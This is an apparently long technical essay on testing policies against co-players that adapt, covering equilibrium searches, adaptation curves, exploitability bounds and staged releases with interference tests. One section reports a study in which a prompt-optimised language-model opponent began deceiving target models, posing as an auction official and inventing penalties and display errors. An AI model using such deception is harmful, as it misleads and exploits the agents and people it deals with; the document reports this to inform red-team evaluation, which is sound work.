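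A monotone game can fit the behavior of agents that aren't playing a game. In a further demonstration, the researchers recorded three feedback controllers regulating a chemical tank and treated the controllers' settings as best responses. A monotone game fitted the records closely, although the controllers were following fixed formulas.

A surrogate is still useful for finding a candidate equilibrium and estimating its distance from the tested state. To avoid assuming the answer, the evaluator should also fit a model without the restriction and compare the two on held-out data. If the unrestricted model predicts best responses much better, the real game probably doesn't satisfy the restriction. Both models need samples from far outside current behaviour, where a second equilibrium might be.

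### Many starting points

An evaluator can search for other equilibria directly in simulation by letting the co-players adapt from many different initial states and checking whether they always reach the same equilibrium.

With more runs, the search can be expected to find smaller basins of attraction. If a second equilibrium attracts a share b of the sampled starting points, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. Sixty runs have a 95 percent chance of finding a basin that covers 5 percent of the starting points, and 500 runs have the same chance of finding one that covers 0.6 percent. These shares depend on how the evaluator chose the starting points. If every run of the stag hunt began with at least 70 percent of the population hunting stag, no number of runs would find the other equilibrium. The sample should therefore include extreme states and past market conditions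 as well as states near the tested one.

A run that ends too early can mislead. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) saw simulated players behave erratically for a long time and then suddenly settle in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*. If some runs haven't settled, extending them is more informative than adding new ones.

*Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) shows that unequal learning rates can change the shape of a basin of attraction. If one co-player learns faster, the same starting point may therefore lead to a different equilibrium, even though the equilibria haven't moved.

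### Raising and lowering the policy's use

An evaluator with few resources can search along a single path by raising the policy's share of interactions in a sandbox in steps, then lowering it through the same steps. If the co-players behave differently at the same share on the way up and on the way down, there may be more than one stable equilibrium.

The stag hunt would show such a difference, but only if the hare-hunting fleet exceeded its 40 percent limit. A test that stopped at 30 percent would have shown no change in either direction. The highest share tested should therefore be well above the planned share.

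Slow adaptation can produce the same pattern even when there is only one equilibrium, because co-players that haven't finished responding to one step lag behind at the next. The evaluator can tell the two cases apart by waiting at one step for about three time constants. By then, a gap caused by slow adaptation will have almost disappeared, but a gap between two equilibria will remain.

This is the weakest of the checks because it finds only equilibria that the policy's own use can trigger. A competitor's failure or a change in the law might push co-players to an equilibrium that the check never reached. However, the check does test the disturbance that the deployer is about to cause.

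### How often learning settles in random games

When none of these checks is possible, studies of how often co-players settle in games with randomly generated payoffs give little support for assuming that they will.

In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) studied two players who take turns choosing the best response to each other's last move. The players either settle on a pair of moves that neither wants to change, or they enter a cycle. When each player has two possible moves and their payoffs are uncorrelated, one game in eight has a cycle. With 30 moves each, 84 percent of games have at least one cycle, and 36 percent have no pair of moves where the players could settle. Competition makes cycles more common. With ten moves each and a correlation of −0.7 between the players' payoffs, only 2.7 percent of games have no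 cycles.

To test whether cycles matter for more realistic learners, Pangallo and colleagues generated 1,000 games with 20 moves per player and ran six learning rules from 100 starting points in each. The share of moves that belonged to cycles was a good predictor of how often learning failed to settle, with a weighted R² above 0.75 for every rule. But the rules agreed only about 60 percent of the time on whether a game would settle. A simulation in which co-players settle under one learning rule is therefore weak evidence that they would settle under another.

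Whether players settle also depends on how long they remember. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated two players with 50 moves each who favour moves that would have done well in the past. Players who forgot quickly tended to settle, especially if one player's gain was the other's loss. With long memories, many pairs never settled. Their behaviour was often chaotic, and a move that was popular at one time could later almost never be played. Galla and Farmer note that memory estimates from experiments with people fall near or inside the chaotic range, although most of those experiments used much smaller games.

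Sanders and colleagues extended the model to between two and five players, with 500 random starts for each setting. More players made a unique stable outcome less likely. In their theory for games with very many moves, when players' payoffs are unrelated, learning settles at a unique point only if the rate of forgetting, divided by how strongly players respond to past payoffs, is greater than √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. This threshold is 1.6 for two players and 4.9 for ten. Below it, players with competing interests tended to behave chaotically, while players with shared interests settled at one of several equilibria.

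These frequencies would apply to a real market only if its payoffs resembled random ones, and in some respects they don't. A seller that charges 3.75 earns almost the same as one that charges 3.76, but in a random game neighbouring moves have unrelated payoffs. Price competition is also often supermodular, while large random games rarely are. Pangallo and colleagues compare their work with Robert May's finding that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable. Many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, which suggests that they aren't typical of random ones. The researchers leave open whether games that people design also differ from typical random games.

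Bichler and colleagues provide some evidence that a game's structure can indicate whether learning will settle. They measure how close a game is to a potential game, in which a single quantity rises whenever any agent improves its own payoff, so agents who improve one at a time can't return to an earlier set of strategies. On their scale of 0 to 1, learning rarely settled in random games that scored below 0.4 and mostly settled in those above 0.6. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher than all-pay auctions, in which losing bidders also pay their bids. Learning settled in the first two, but not in the all-pay auction when bidders knew one another's valuations. When valuations were private, gradient-based learners found the all-pay auction's equilibrium. So even among designed markets, a change in the payment rule or in what bidders know can determine whether co-players settle.

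Teams of AI agents that share one score form a potential game, because any agent that improves its own result improves everyone's. If they take turns adapting, they can't cycle, but they may stop at any of several equilibria, some much worse than others, so the evaluator should focus on varying the starting points. Cycles are the greater concern for competing traders or bidders with many possible strategies, so there the evaluator should run the simulation for longer and with more than one learning rule.

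## Confirming the result with co-players that adapt

The checks so far estimate a frozen test's error from how fast co-players adapt, how far the policy moves them and where they settle. An evaluator can also measure the error directly by letting simulated co-players adapt to the new policy and then scoring it again. This adaptive test takes more computation than a frozen one, but it may reveal a mistake in any of the earlier estimates.

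### The adaptation curve

The evaluator puts the new policy in a sandbox with the co-players, lets them learn, and saves a copy of them after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. An update is one revision of a co-player's behaviour, such as a new price, an edited prompt or a training step. The evaluator then scores the policy against each saved copy. Each point on the resulting curve comes from a test against fixed co-players, and the point at zero updates is the original test.

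Suppose that with each update, the rival in the pricing problem closes 1 percent of the remaining gap between its price and the firm's new price of 3.75. Before the cut, the firm sold 5 units and earned 25.

| Updates | Rival's price | Sales (proxy) | Profit (true objective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 28.13 |
| 10 | 4.88 | 7.38 | 27.68 |
| 100 | 4.21 | 6.71 | 25.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 23.44 |

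As before, the price cut would look like a success at every point if we measured only sales, but profit falls below its old level somewhere between 100 and 1,000 updates. The curve also shows that extra profit per extra sale drops before then, from 1.25 at the start to 0.09 after 100 updates.

The evaluator should read the curve at the number of updates the rival will make within the horizon, which depends on how often it adapts. Over ten weeks, a rival that revises its price weekly makes 10 updates, and the frozen test overstates profit by only 0.45 at the end. A rival that revises daily makes 70, and profit falls to 25.76. One that revises hourly makes 1,680 and has finished adapting. If the firm cares about mean profit, the evaluator should average the curve up to the rival's last update within the horizon.

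A flat curve supports the frozen test if every point up to the expected number of updates is within the tolerated error of the first point. But a simulated co-player that fails to learn also produces a flat curve. To rule this out, the evaluator can run the same co-players against a policy with a known weakness and check that they learn to exploit it.

The co-players must also be the same at every point on the curve. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested methods for choosing which language model to send into a repeated game. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, the best method scored 47.7 out of 100 against fixed models and 72.4 against opponents that were also learning which model to send. The two sets of opponents were different, and the researchers warn against comparing the scores, so the higher score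 may not mean that adaptation helped. They also found that single-round comparisons between models needed about 150 repetitions before the number of detectable differences levelled off. With fewer repetitions, a small drop in the curve may be chance.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) reports detectors' miss rates at two points as agents adapt to them. The researchers froze four detectors and trained new agents for 100 updates to evade each one. The best detector's miss rate rose by 6 to 8 percentage points and never exceeded 23 percent. In the worst case, a detector trained only against static agents ended with a miss rate of 81 percent.

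### Changes that come late

Some changes need far more than 1,000 updates. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) describes earlier studies of pricing algorithms that had learned with a training partner to collude, or keep prices above the competitive level. When researchers paired the algorithms with unfamiliar partners, collusion could fade at first and then return after roughly 40,000 rounds. An adaptive test that stopped at 1,000 rounds could therefore show competition and miss the later rise in prices. The return would take about 28 days at one round a minute, but more than four and a half years at one round an hour, which is beyond most horizons.

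Late changes are also likely when a co-player must find a better strategy by chance before it can improve. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of teams that play capture-the-flag. Scores alternated between long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one run, the best score rose from 0.377 to 0.617 at round 200, and across runs these jumps came between rounds 80 and 370. Opponents that learn this way could look harmless for 100 updates and then improve sharply.

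The evaluator should therefore continue past the expected number of updates where the budget allows, and take extra measurements between any two neighbouring scores that differ by more than the tolerated error. The co-players' payoffs can help the evaluator decide when to stop. If they are still rising, the policy's score may still change. Level payoffs are weaker evidence that the score has settled, because the co-players may start improving again.

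### Choosing who adapts, how and from where

The most important co-players to include are those that adapt fastest or have the largest effect on the score. Co-players that respond to one another should adapt together, so that the test includes the feedback between them. The policy under test should stay fixed unless it will keep learning after release.

If sellers will edit their agents' prompts every night, a simulation that retrains a small neural network instead may adapt at the wrong speed and find different strategies. Simulated co-players should also start from the real ones' current behaviour. In the detector study, new attackers that started as the kind of agent one detector had trained against ended up evading it 31 percent of the time. Attackers with the same training budget and goal but a different starting policy reached 64 percent.

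The computation needed to adapt co-players varies widely. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used 68 specialised chips for a day to train opponents against chess and Go programs. Editing co-players' prompts can take much less computation. If the policy itself is slow to run, co-players can practise against a faster imitation, as researchers did for a program that plays the board game Diplomacy in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). They expected the imitation to be easier to exploit than the original, so the result probably overstates what a similar opponent could gain from the real program.

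Using real outside co-players would avoid the need to simulate them, but Lyu and Xu point out that each use of a strategy shows the opponent what it does. A test with a competitor's agent may therefore start the adaptation that the evaluator wanted to predict.

### Self-interested co-players and saboteurs

The co-players' goal determines what an adaptive test measures. A self-interested co-player tries to raise its own payoff and harms the deployer only when doing so helps it. An adversary tries to lower the policy's score, even if its own payoff falls too. These goals are the same if one side's gain is always the other's loss, but they differ in most markets and shared tasks.

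*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) includes a game in which two agents earn a reward by collecting coins of the same colour. Adversaries that learned only to lower their partner's reward stopped collecting coins, and all seven policies under test scored zero, including two that had scored 0.98 in training. No policy can succeed with such a partner, so the test couldn't separate good policies from bad ones.

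They solve this by requiring an adversary's behaviour to be a best response to at least one policy its partner might follow. This rules out pointless sabotage but still allows genuine incompatibility. In a cooking game, a policy that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with a partner found this way. The policy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen, but the partner moved counterclockwise, so they blocked each other.

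A self-interested partner that could adapt to this policy would learn to move clockwise, because both cooks share the reward. The score of 4.6 therefore reflects poor initial coordination rather than the result after adaptation. An evaluator should use self-interested co-players to predict ordinary deployed performance. Adversaries are appropriate when someone outside the test would gain from the policy's failure, such as a fraudster or a competitor trying to drive the deployer out of the market.

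### Profit-seeking opponents in four economic games

An opponent's self-interest alone can ruin a policy's results. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four two-player games of at most ten turns each. In every game the opponent was GPT-5.2, prompted to maximise its own payoff.

The researchers then improved the opponent's prompt over five rounds of search. In each round, they generated three variants of every prompt in a small pool, played them against the unchanged target and kept the four that earned the most. The search used only the opponent's profit as information. It tested at most 12 new prompts a round, or about 60 in total. The table shows the range, across the six targets, of the opponent's average profit over 20 new games with each target.

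| Game | Original opponent | Opponent after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting 100 units, where each side has costs of 30 | 20.3 to 22.0 | 39.1 to 65.0 |
| Sealed-bid auction for an item worth 30 to each bidder | 4.5 to 14.5 | 16.8 to 29.2 |
| Buying a service worth 80 that costs the seller 40 | 17.9 to 29.1 | 36.8 to 60.3 |
| Funding a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each side | 14.5 to 21.0 | 30.0 to 70.0 |

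Tests against the original opponent gave little sign of this. In the splitting game, an even split gives each side a profit of 20, about what the original opponent earned. After the search, all six targets lost money on average, although they could have refused every offer at no cost. In the funding game, the opponent that earned 70 did so by persuading its target to pay the full 100 for a project worth 70 to the opponent.

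The opponent began to deceive without being told to, because deception was profitable. It claimed that the display had swapped the two players' shares, posed as an auction official who had capped bids at 3, and invented penalties for slow agreement. Predictions from a test against the original, fixed opponent would have been badly wrong after five rounds of adaptation.

Wang and colleagues then tried to harden the targets. They took the most damaging games, had each target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its prompt. In the splitting game, average losses of 2.4 to 25.0 turned into profits of 1.6 to 9.3. But the opponents came from the previous search and could not adapt to the rules, so the hardened policy had only passed a test against fixed opponents. The paper reports preliminary evidence that most hardened targets also did well against newly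 optimised opponents, while a minority needed more rounds of hardening. The evaluator needs a new curve whenever a deployer changes a policy because of an adaptive test.

The study probably overstates how easily some real counterparties could adapt, because its opponent could practise repeatedly against an unchanging target and learn the exact profit it made each time. But the study used only one opponent model and one search method, so a more capable opponent might have found worse failures.

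### Why a trained best response gives only a lower bound

A policy's exploitability is how much more a co-player could earn against it than against an optimal policy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it can be written as

exploitability of π = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the payoff of a co-player that follows policy σ, and v is the most it could earn against an optimal policy. If everyone except one player is fixed, finding the best σ is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, so an evaluator can train a co-player to approximate it. The trained co-player is only one of the policies covered by the maximum. Its payoff can't exceed the maximum, but may fall well short of it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which tests a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, describes its own best-response scores as a lower bound for this reason.

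Timbers and colleagues measured the shortfall in games where they could calculate the exact answer. In small dice and card games, opponents that used neural networks found between 86 and 97 percent of the possible gain. In a larger poker game, their method found 99 percent of the gain against a player that acted at random, but only 69 percent against one that always called. A simpler method designed for poker found 65 percent against the random player and 99 percent against the one that always called. An evaluator who used either method alone would have missed about a third of the possible gain against one of the two players.

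A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety. In chess, the trained opponent learned to exploit an early version of a program but not later ones. Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Starting from a better policy can solve this problem. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) started their opponents from a policy that imitated human players of competitive Pokémon. After 3 million training steps, these opponents won nearly every game against each of four strong agents. One of the four had won games against a world championship qualifier, but strong human players also learned to beat it after enough games.

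Testing against a strong fixed opponent can't replace testing against one that adapts. Timbers and colleagues found that, in a small poker game, a nearly optimal player won only 30 percent of what a best response could have won from a weak player. The nearly optimal player played safely instead of exploiting the weak player's particular mistakes.

Outside games with exactly opposed interests, a search that falls slightly short of the co-player's best payoff can miss a larger loss for the deployer. When the firm charges 3.75, the rival earns 18.75 by staying at 5, 23.44 by matching the cut and 23.63 with its best response of 3.44. A search for the rival's best response that stopped at 3.75 would find 96 percent of the rival's possible gain but only 80 percent of the firm's loss, because the firm's profit falls from 23.44 to 22.27 when the rival cuts its price further to 3.44.

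Repeating the training from several starting points tightens the bound. The evaluator should then measure the best co-player again in new games, since the winner among many noisy runs may have been lucky. The amount of training that co-player needed is also informative. In Go, the trained opponent always found a way to win, but took much longer to find it when the program searched further ahead. If co-players will make only 100 updates before the horizon, a weakness that takes a million updates to find may not matter, unless they can practise elsewhere on a copy of the policy.

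### Unfamiliar opponents are not adapting opponents

Some evaluators test a policy against opponents it has never played. This helps detect a mismatch at launch, but it doesn't measure adaptation if the new opponents are also fixed.

In the capture-the-flag study, each evolved strategy played 20 games against each of five opponents used during its development and five held-out ones. The researchers' own method added its best strategies to the opponent pool as it ran, while a competing method, ShinkaEvolve, kept its pool fixed. The table shows average win rates over three runs with the same language model.

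| Method | Familiar opponents | Unfamiliar opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Growing pool of opponents | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| Fixed pool (ShinkaEvolve) | 78.0% | 34.2% |

The fixed pool looked slightly better against familiar opponents, although that difference is within the variation between runs. It did much worse against unfamiliar ones. But all ten opponents followed handwritten rules and never learned, so the study doesn't show how either strategy would fare against opponents that had adapted to it.

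It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the growing pool, because the method gave more weight to difficult opponents and retested promising strategies over more games. When Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, in a single run each, performance fell most without the longer tests. Scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. An evaluator who plays very few games at each point of an adaptation curve to save money might learn almost nothing from the curve.

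Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Outcome Looks Right But Discipline Fails*, tested trained policies against each other in a simulated market with two hotels. Each hotel has 100 rooms to sell over 30 days and chooses among seven prices. They had trained the policies against a rival that followed a fixed pricing rule, and the policies could not observe how many rooms the rival had left. One policy observed the rival's last three prices, and the other observed only its own.

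Zhu and Chang then removed the fixed rival, froze both policies and paired them in every combination. Revenue per available room stayed between 107.4 and 108.0, close to the 108 they had earned against the fixed rule. In mixed pairs, the policy with access to its rival's prices earned about 0.4 more. The policies didn't immediately start a price war, as they might have if they had worked only against the original rival. Zhu and Chang say this does not prove the policies safe when both hotels keep learning, and that a learning rival could degrade the result. On an adaptation curve, their test adds a result for a new co-player at zero updates.

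Their experiments also support recording more than one measure. In a separate bidding task, an agent that always copied an expert's most likely bid earned 0.475 per step, almost the same as the expert's 0.482. But it placed 60 percent of its bids at the middle of five levels, compared with the expert's 43 percent. Rivals usually see each other's prices or bids but not revenue, so they can adapt differently to two policies with the same score.

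### Whether simulated adaptation is realistic

A simulated co-player may learn faster than a real one, have different goals or find strategies that no firm would try, so an adaptive test could be less accurate than one with fixed co-players. But testing against fixed co-players also amounts to predicting that real ones won't adapt. The evaluator can check both predictions against records of how co-players responded to earlier changes.

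Suppose the firm cut its price from 5 to 4.5 last year, and records show that the rival's price had fallen by 0.40 three months later. The evaluator replays that cut in simulations with three learning rules. The table compares the rules' predictions for that cut and for the planned cut of 1.25, assuming the response is proportional to the cut.

| Simulated rival | Predicted response to last year's cut | Predicted profit three months after the new cut |
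|---|---|---|
| Learning rule A | 0.42 | 24.19 |
| Learning rule B | 0.36 | 24.75 |
| Learning rule C | 0.05 | 27.66 |
| Frozen | 0.00 | 28.13 |

Rules A and B come close to the rival's recorded response to last year's cut, and both predict a profit below the old level of 25. Rule C and the frozen rival predict a gain, but both would have been badly wrong about that response. If the rival had barely reacted, the frozen test would have been more realistic, and A and B would have been misleading.

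A learning rule that fits past behaviour may still forecast poorly, because rules that fit the response to one small price change may predict different responses to a larger one. The evaluator should check whether every rule that fits the records leads to the same decision. Luo and colleagues found substantial differences between rules in simulated price competition. Policies trained with Q-learning could keep colluding with an opponent that had learned its best response to them. Policies trained with UCB, a rule that favours promising actions it has tried less often, colluded with their training partners, but best-responding opponents could often exploit them.

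The same learning rule can produce different outcomes under different conditions. With Q-learning, collusion was weaker over shorter horizons and when the agents started with pessimistic estimates of their future profits. Collusion also fell substantially when the firms had different costs and chose their strategies rationally, although earlier work with identical algorithms found that it persisted despite cost differences. A simulation should therefore vary the co-players' costs and starting beliefs as well as their learning rule.

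If plausible simulations lead to different decisions, the adaptive test hasn't confirmed the result against fixed co-players, and averaging the simulations' scores would hide the difference. The evaluator can look for older records that distinguish between the adaptation rules that are still plausible, or collect new records by running the policy in a small part of the real market.

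## Using a staged release as the last check

In a staged release, the deployer uses the new policy in part of the real market and raises its share in steps. The co-players have their real goals and adapt at their real speeds, so the evaluator no longer has to choose a learning rule for them. Many technology companies already release software this way to catch faults early. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how LinkedIn raises a new feature's share from 1 to 5, 10 and 25 percent before measuring its effect at 50 percent. Each step gives co-players a larger change to respond to, so the sequence can reveal reactions that a trial at a single share would miss.

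### What a comparison at one share misses

Suppose the firm in the pricing problem sells many similar items, and the new policy cuts the price from 5 to 3.75 on a randomly chosen share w of them. The rival matches the firm's average price. The table shows the profit per item once the rival's price has settled.

| Share w | Rival's price | Discounted items | Untouched items | Difference | Mean of all items |
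|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | – | 25.00 | – | 25.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.88 | 27.66 | 24.38 | +3.28 | 24.70 |
| 0.5 | 4.38 | 25.78 | 21.88 | +3.91 | 23.83 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 23.44 | – | – | 23.44 |

Discounted items earn more than untouched ones at both intermediate shares, and their lead grows, yet the firm's mean profit falls at every step. The new price would look better in an A/B test, which compares two randomly chosen groups over the same period. Any single item does earn more at 3.75, given what the rival charges at the time. But both groups face the same rival, so subtracting one group's profit from the other's removes most of the effect of the rival's reaction.

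The warning sign is the profit on the untouched items, which drops from 25 to 24.38 and then to 21.88 even though the firm never changed their price. A trial that stayed at 10 percent could show the first drop if the firm had earlier records, but a slow month might explain it equally well. A drop that deepens each time the share rises is better evidence of a reaction, although a declining market could produce the same pattern.

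### Testing for interference between steps

In statistics, interference occurs when the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. Here the units are items and the treatment is the new price. The rival's reaction is a form of interference, because discounts on some items lower the profit on others. Han and colleagues developed tests for interference that compare two or more steps of a release.

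Their simpler test relies on two assumptions. Outcomes at each step depend only on the treatments in use at that step, and anything else that changes over time, such as a holiday, shifts all units equally. The test has four steps:

1. Pair each unit that had the new policy at both stages of the release with a similar unit that had it at neither.
2. Calculate the average difference in outcome within the pairs at each stage. The test statistic is the size of the change in this average from one stage to the next.
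3. For each pair, randomly swap or keep the order of its two results, then recalculate the statistic. Repeat this many times.
4. Add 1 to the number of reshuffled statistics at least as large as the real one, and divide by the number of reshuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

Without interference, the order of the results would not matter, so the statistic for the actual order should be typical of those for reshuffled orders. In the pricing example, the average difference rises from 3.28 to 3.91, which gives a statistic of 0.63. If none of 200 reshuffles reached that value, the p-value would be 1/201, or about 0.005.

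Han and colleagues applied the test at LinkedIn to a feature that improved the member data advertisers use to choose their audience. When few members had the improved data, those members attracted more ads than the others. As the share rose, more of them competed for advertising budgets that hardly grew, and the difference shrank. They found strong interference between the 10 and 25 percent stages. Interference can also widen the difference, as in the pricing example, so an evaluator shouldn't take a growing lead as reassurance.

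However, the test attributes any equal shift in both groups to the passage of time. Between shares of 10 and 50 percent, the untouched items lose 2.50 and the discounted ones lose 1.88, and the statistic measures only the difference between these losses. If the rival's reaction had lowered every item by 2.50, the statistic would have been zero and the test would have missed the reaction.

The first assumption also fails if customers buy eagerly when a price drops and then lose interest. The difference then changes without any interference, and the test gives a false positive. If the rival adapts slowly, the test may find nothing because the rival has barely changed its behavior between stages.

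Han and colleagues also offer a more general test that needs neither assumption. It checks whether units whose own treatment stayed the same had larger changes in outcomes when more of their neighbours received the new policy. Neighbours might be a user's friends or an advertiser's competitors. The evaluator has to guess who affects whom, but a wrong guess makes interference harder to detect without causing extra false alarms.

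In simulations on a network of 1,657 Facebook users at Swarthmore College, using more stages made interference easier to detect, and the simpler test detected it more often than the general one. Users had about 74 friends on average, so with half of all users treated, the treated share of a typical user's friends would be within about 6 percentage points of 50 percent. Between stages, that share doubles from about 25 to 50 percent for nearly everyone, so the simpler test can use a much larger difference in exposure.

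The general test would not help with the rival in the pricing example. The test relies on exposure varying between items, but the rival responds to the firm's average price, so every item has the same exposure to the others.

### Modelling how the effect spreads

To predict what a full release would do, the firm must not only detect interference but also estimate the total treatment effect, which is the mean outcome with every unit treated minus the mean with none treated. Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, use the stages of a release to choose between models of how units affect one another. They fit each model to all stages but one, predict the omitted stage, repeat this for every stage, and keep the model with the smallest average squared error. Each stage treats a different share of units, so a model does well only if it can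 predict outcomes at a share it wasn't fitted to, which a forecast of full release also requires.

They tested this on simulated markets with 1,000 advertisers, in which the treatment raised an advertiser's outcome by 5 directly and by 2 for each treated neighbour. The method chose among a model with the correct network, one with a wrong network and one without interference. It chose a wrong model in 12.6 percent of runs when the share of advertisers treated rose by 10 percentage points in each of five periods, and in 81.2 percent when the share stayed at 50 percent for five periods. Both versions had the same number of observations, so the lower error rate came from varying the share.

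Time trends weaken the method. When Boyarsky and colleagues added changes over time and lasting differences between advertisers, the method's error rate rose to 19.6 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for ordinary cross-validation, which pools all the periods. Releases usually have five stages or fewer, so there are few readings to separate a trend from a response to the share. Separating them is even harder in the pricing example because every item is equally exposed to the rival's reaction. A model that allows a free adjustment for each period could therefore attribute the entire decline shared by both groups to time.

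The method can also identify only the best of the models it compares. Boyarsky and colleagues advise including a model that assumes no interference. If that model ranks best despite good reasons to expect interference, the other models probably describe the interference badly.

### Predicting a full release from small shares

Under some conditions, the firm can predict the effect of a full release without knowing who affects whom. Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2022), in *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge*, assume that each unit's outcome is a sum of effects from small groups of treated units, with at most β units in a group. The expected mean outcome is then a polynomial of degree β in the share, and β + 1 readings determine it. In the pricing example, the degree is 2:

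mean profit = 25 − 3.125w + 1.5625w²

Exact readings at 0, 5 and 10 percent are therefore enough to predict the profit of 23.44 at full release. But if the reading at 5 percent were 0.01 too low, the prediction would rise by 3.60 to 27.04, and the policy would seem profitable. With readings at 0, 25 and 50 percent, the same error in the middle reading would change the prediction by only 0.08.

*Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2024) reduces this problem by raising the share further within a selected part of the population and leaving everyone else untreated. The firm could select a fifth of its markets and raise the share to 50 percent there, which keeps the overall share at 10 percent. The estimate is biased if effects cross between selected and unselected markets, so the firm should select markets with few links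 to the rest. This works if the rival sets a separate price in each market. A rival with one national price would respond only to the overall share of 10 percent.

A threshold in the rival's response can make all these predictions wrong. For example, the earlier rival that matches only cuts of more than 1 might respond to the firm's average price. At a release share of w, the average cut is 1.25w, so the rival reacts only when the share passes 80 percent. Mean profit is 25.31, 25.78 and 26.56 at shares of 10, 25 and 50 percent. Extending the straight line through these figures gives 28.13 at full release, but the actual profit will be 23.44.

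More data from the same shares would not reveal the threshold. Cortez and colleagues note that low-degree polynomials generally can't represent thresholds, and Boyarsky and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if interference began at 51 percent and the release stopped at 50. *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?* (2025) explains why the firm has to make some assumption. With ten items and three periods, the firm could allocate a treatment in 2³⁰ (about a billion) ways, but it observes the outcome of only one.

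The firm can look for a threshold by releasing the policy to 100 percent of a few separate markets before expanding it far in the others. A rival that decides market by market would then react only in those few, which limits the damage. The same precaution helps with tipping points like the one in the stag hunt, where withdrawing the policy would not undo the collapse. If the rival sets a single national price, no release below 80 percent will trigger the reaction, so the firm has to rely on sandbox tests with larger changes.

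### Designing the release

Each step should last for several of the co-players' time constants. Suppose the rival's time constant is three months and the firm goes directly from 0 to 50 percent. After one month, the rival has completed only 28 percent of its adjustment and mean profit is 25.79, so the step looks like a success. After nine months, mean profit is 23.96, close to the settled figure of 23.83. Boyarsky and colleagues likewise assume that interference has taken full effect before anyone records the outcome of a step.

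Four steps of nine months would take three years, which may be longer than the policy's useful life. The firm can use fewer steps, or shorten them and fit the exponential adaptation curve to the readings within each one. If the horizon is much shorter than the time constant, a step needs to last only as long as the horizon, because the outcome won't settle until after the period that matters.

The firm should also keep some separate markets free of the new policy to show what would have happened without it. Cortez and colleagues suggest estimating time trends from individuals who remain under baseline conditions and subtracting those trends from the results. If the firm used untouched items in the same market for this, it would also subtract the rival's reaction. At a share of 10 percent, the correction would raise the mean from 24.70 to 25.33, making a loss look like a gain.

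A market is separate only if the co-players' reactions can't reach it. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) applies this principle to the spread of Community Health Centers. It estimates their total effect on mortality using counties that never adopted the programme and were still more than 75 miles from exposure. For a firm, physical distance may be a poor guide to separation, since a distant market is still exposed if a rival sets prices for both markets from one office.

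With separate markets, the firm can measure the total effect as well as the difference between discounted and untouched items. Suppose a good season adds 1 to the profit on every item. At a 10 percent share, mean profit would rise from 25 to 25.70, but the separate markets would earn 26, so the firm could see the loss of 0.30.

The firm would need many markets to detect such a small loss. Suppose chance changes in profit vary between markets with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the firm wants the loss to be at least two standard errors. At a 10 percent share, it would need about 22 markets with the policy and 22 without. At 50 percent, where the loss is 1.17, two of each would be enough. A small first step may therefore be safe but uninformative, so the firm shouldn't go to 100 percent just because it detected no loss.

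### Stopping rules

The firm should decide before the release what results would make it pause or withdraw the policy. Otherwise, it can explain away each bad result. For example, it might withdraw the policy if mean profit at the end of a step is more than 0.25 below the mean in the separate markets, and pause if profit on untouched items is more than 0.50 below that mean. At the 10 percent step, mean profit is 0.30 below and profit on untouched items is 0.63 below, so both rules would apply even though profit on the discounted items is much higher.

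Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the firm makes four independent checks, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19 percent. Han and colleagues fix the number of stages in advance and leave open how to adapt their test for a firm that wants to stop as soon as it detects interference. A simple but cautious solution is to limit each of the four checks to a 1.25 percent chance of a false alarm, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5 percent.

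Another approach is to limit the total loss. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes an algorithm that starts with a fixed loss budget and, at each stage, raises the share as fast as it can while keeping the probability of exhausting the remaining budget low. In the pricing example, the budget would have to count losses relative to the separate markets, because the difference between discounted and untouched items would never show a loss.

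### Co-players that know they are in a trial

A large trial in online advertising shows how firms can behave differently in a trial than in a full release. Google planned to remove from its Chrome browser the third-party cookies that let advertisers track people across websites, and to offer replacement tools. In the first half of 2024, advertising firms tested the change on a small part of Chrome's traffic, with oversight from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) reports that publishers earned about 30 percent less per ad shown without cookies, even with the new tools.

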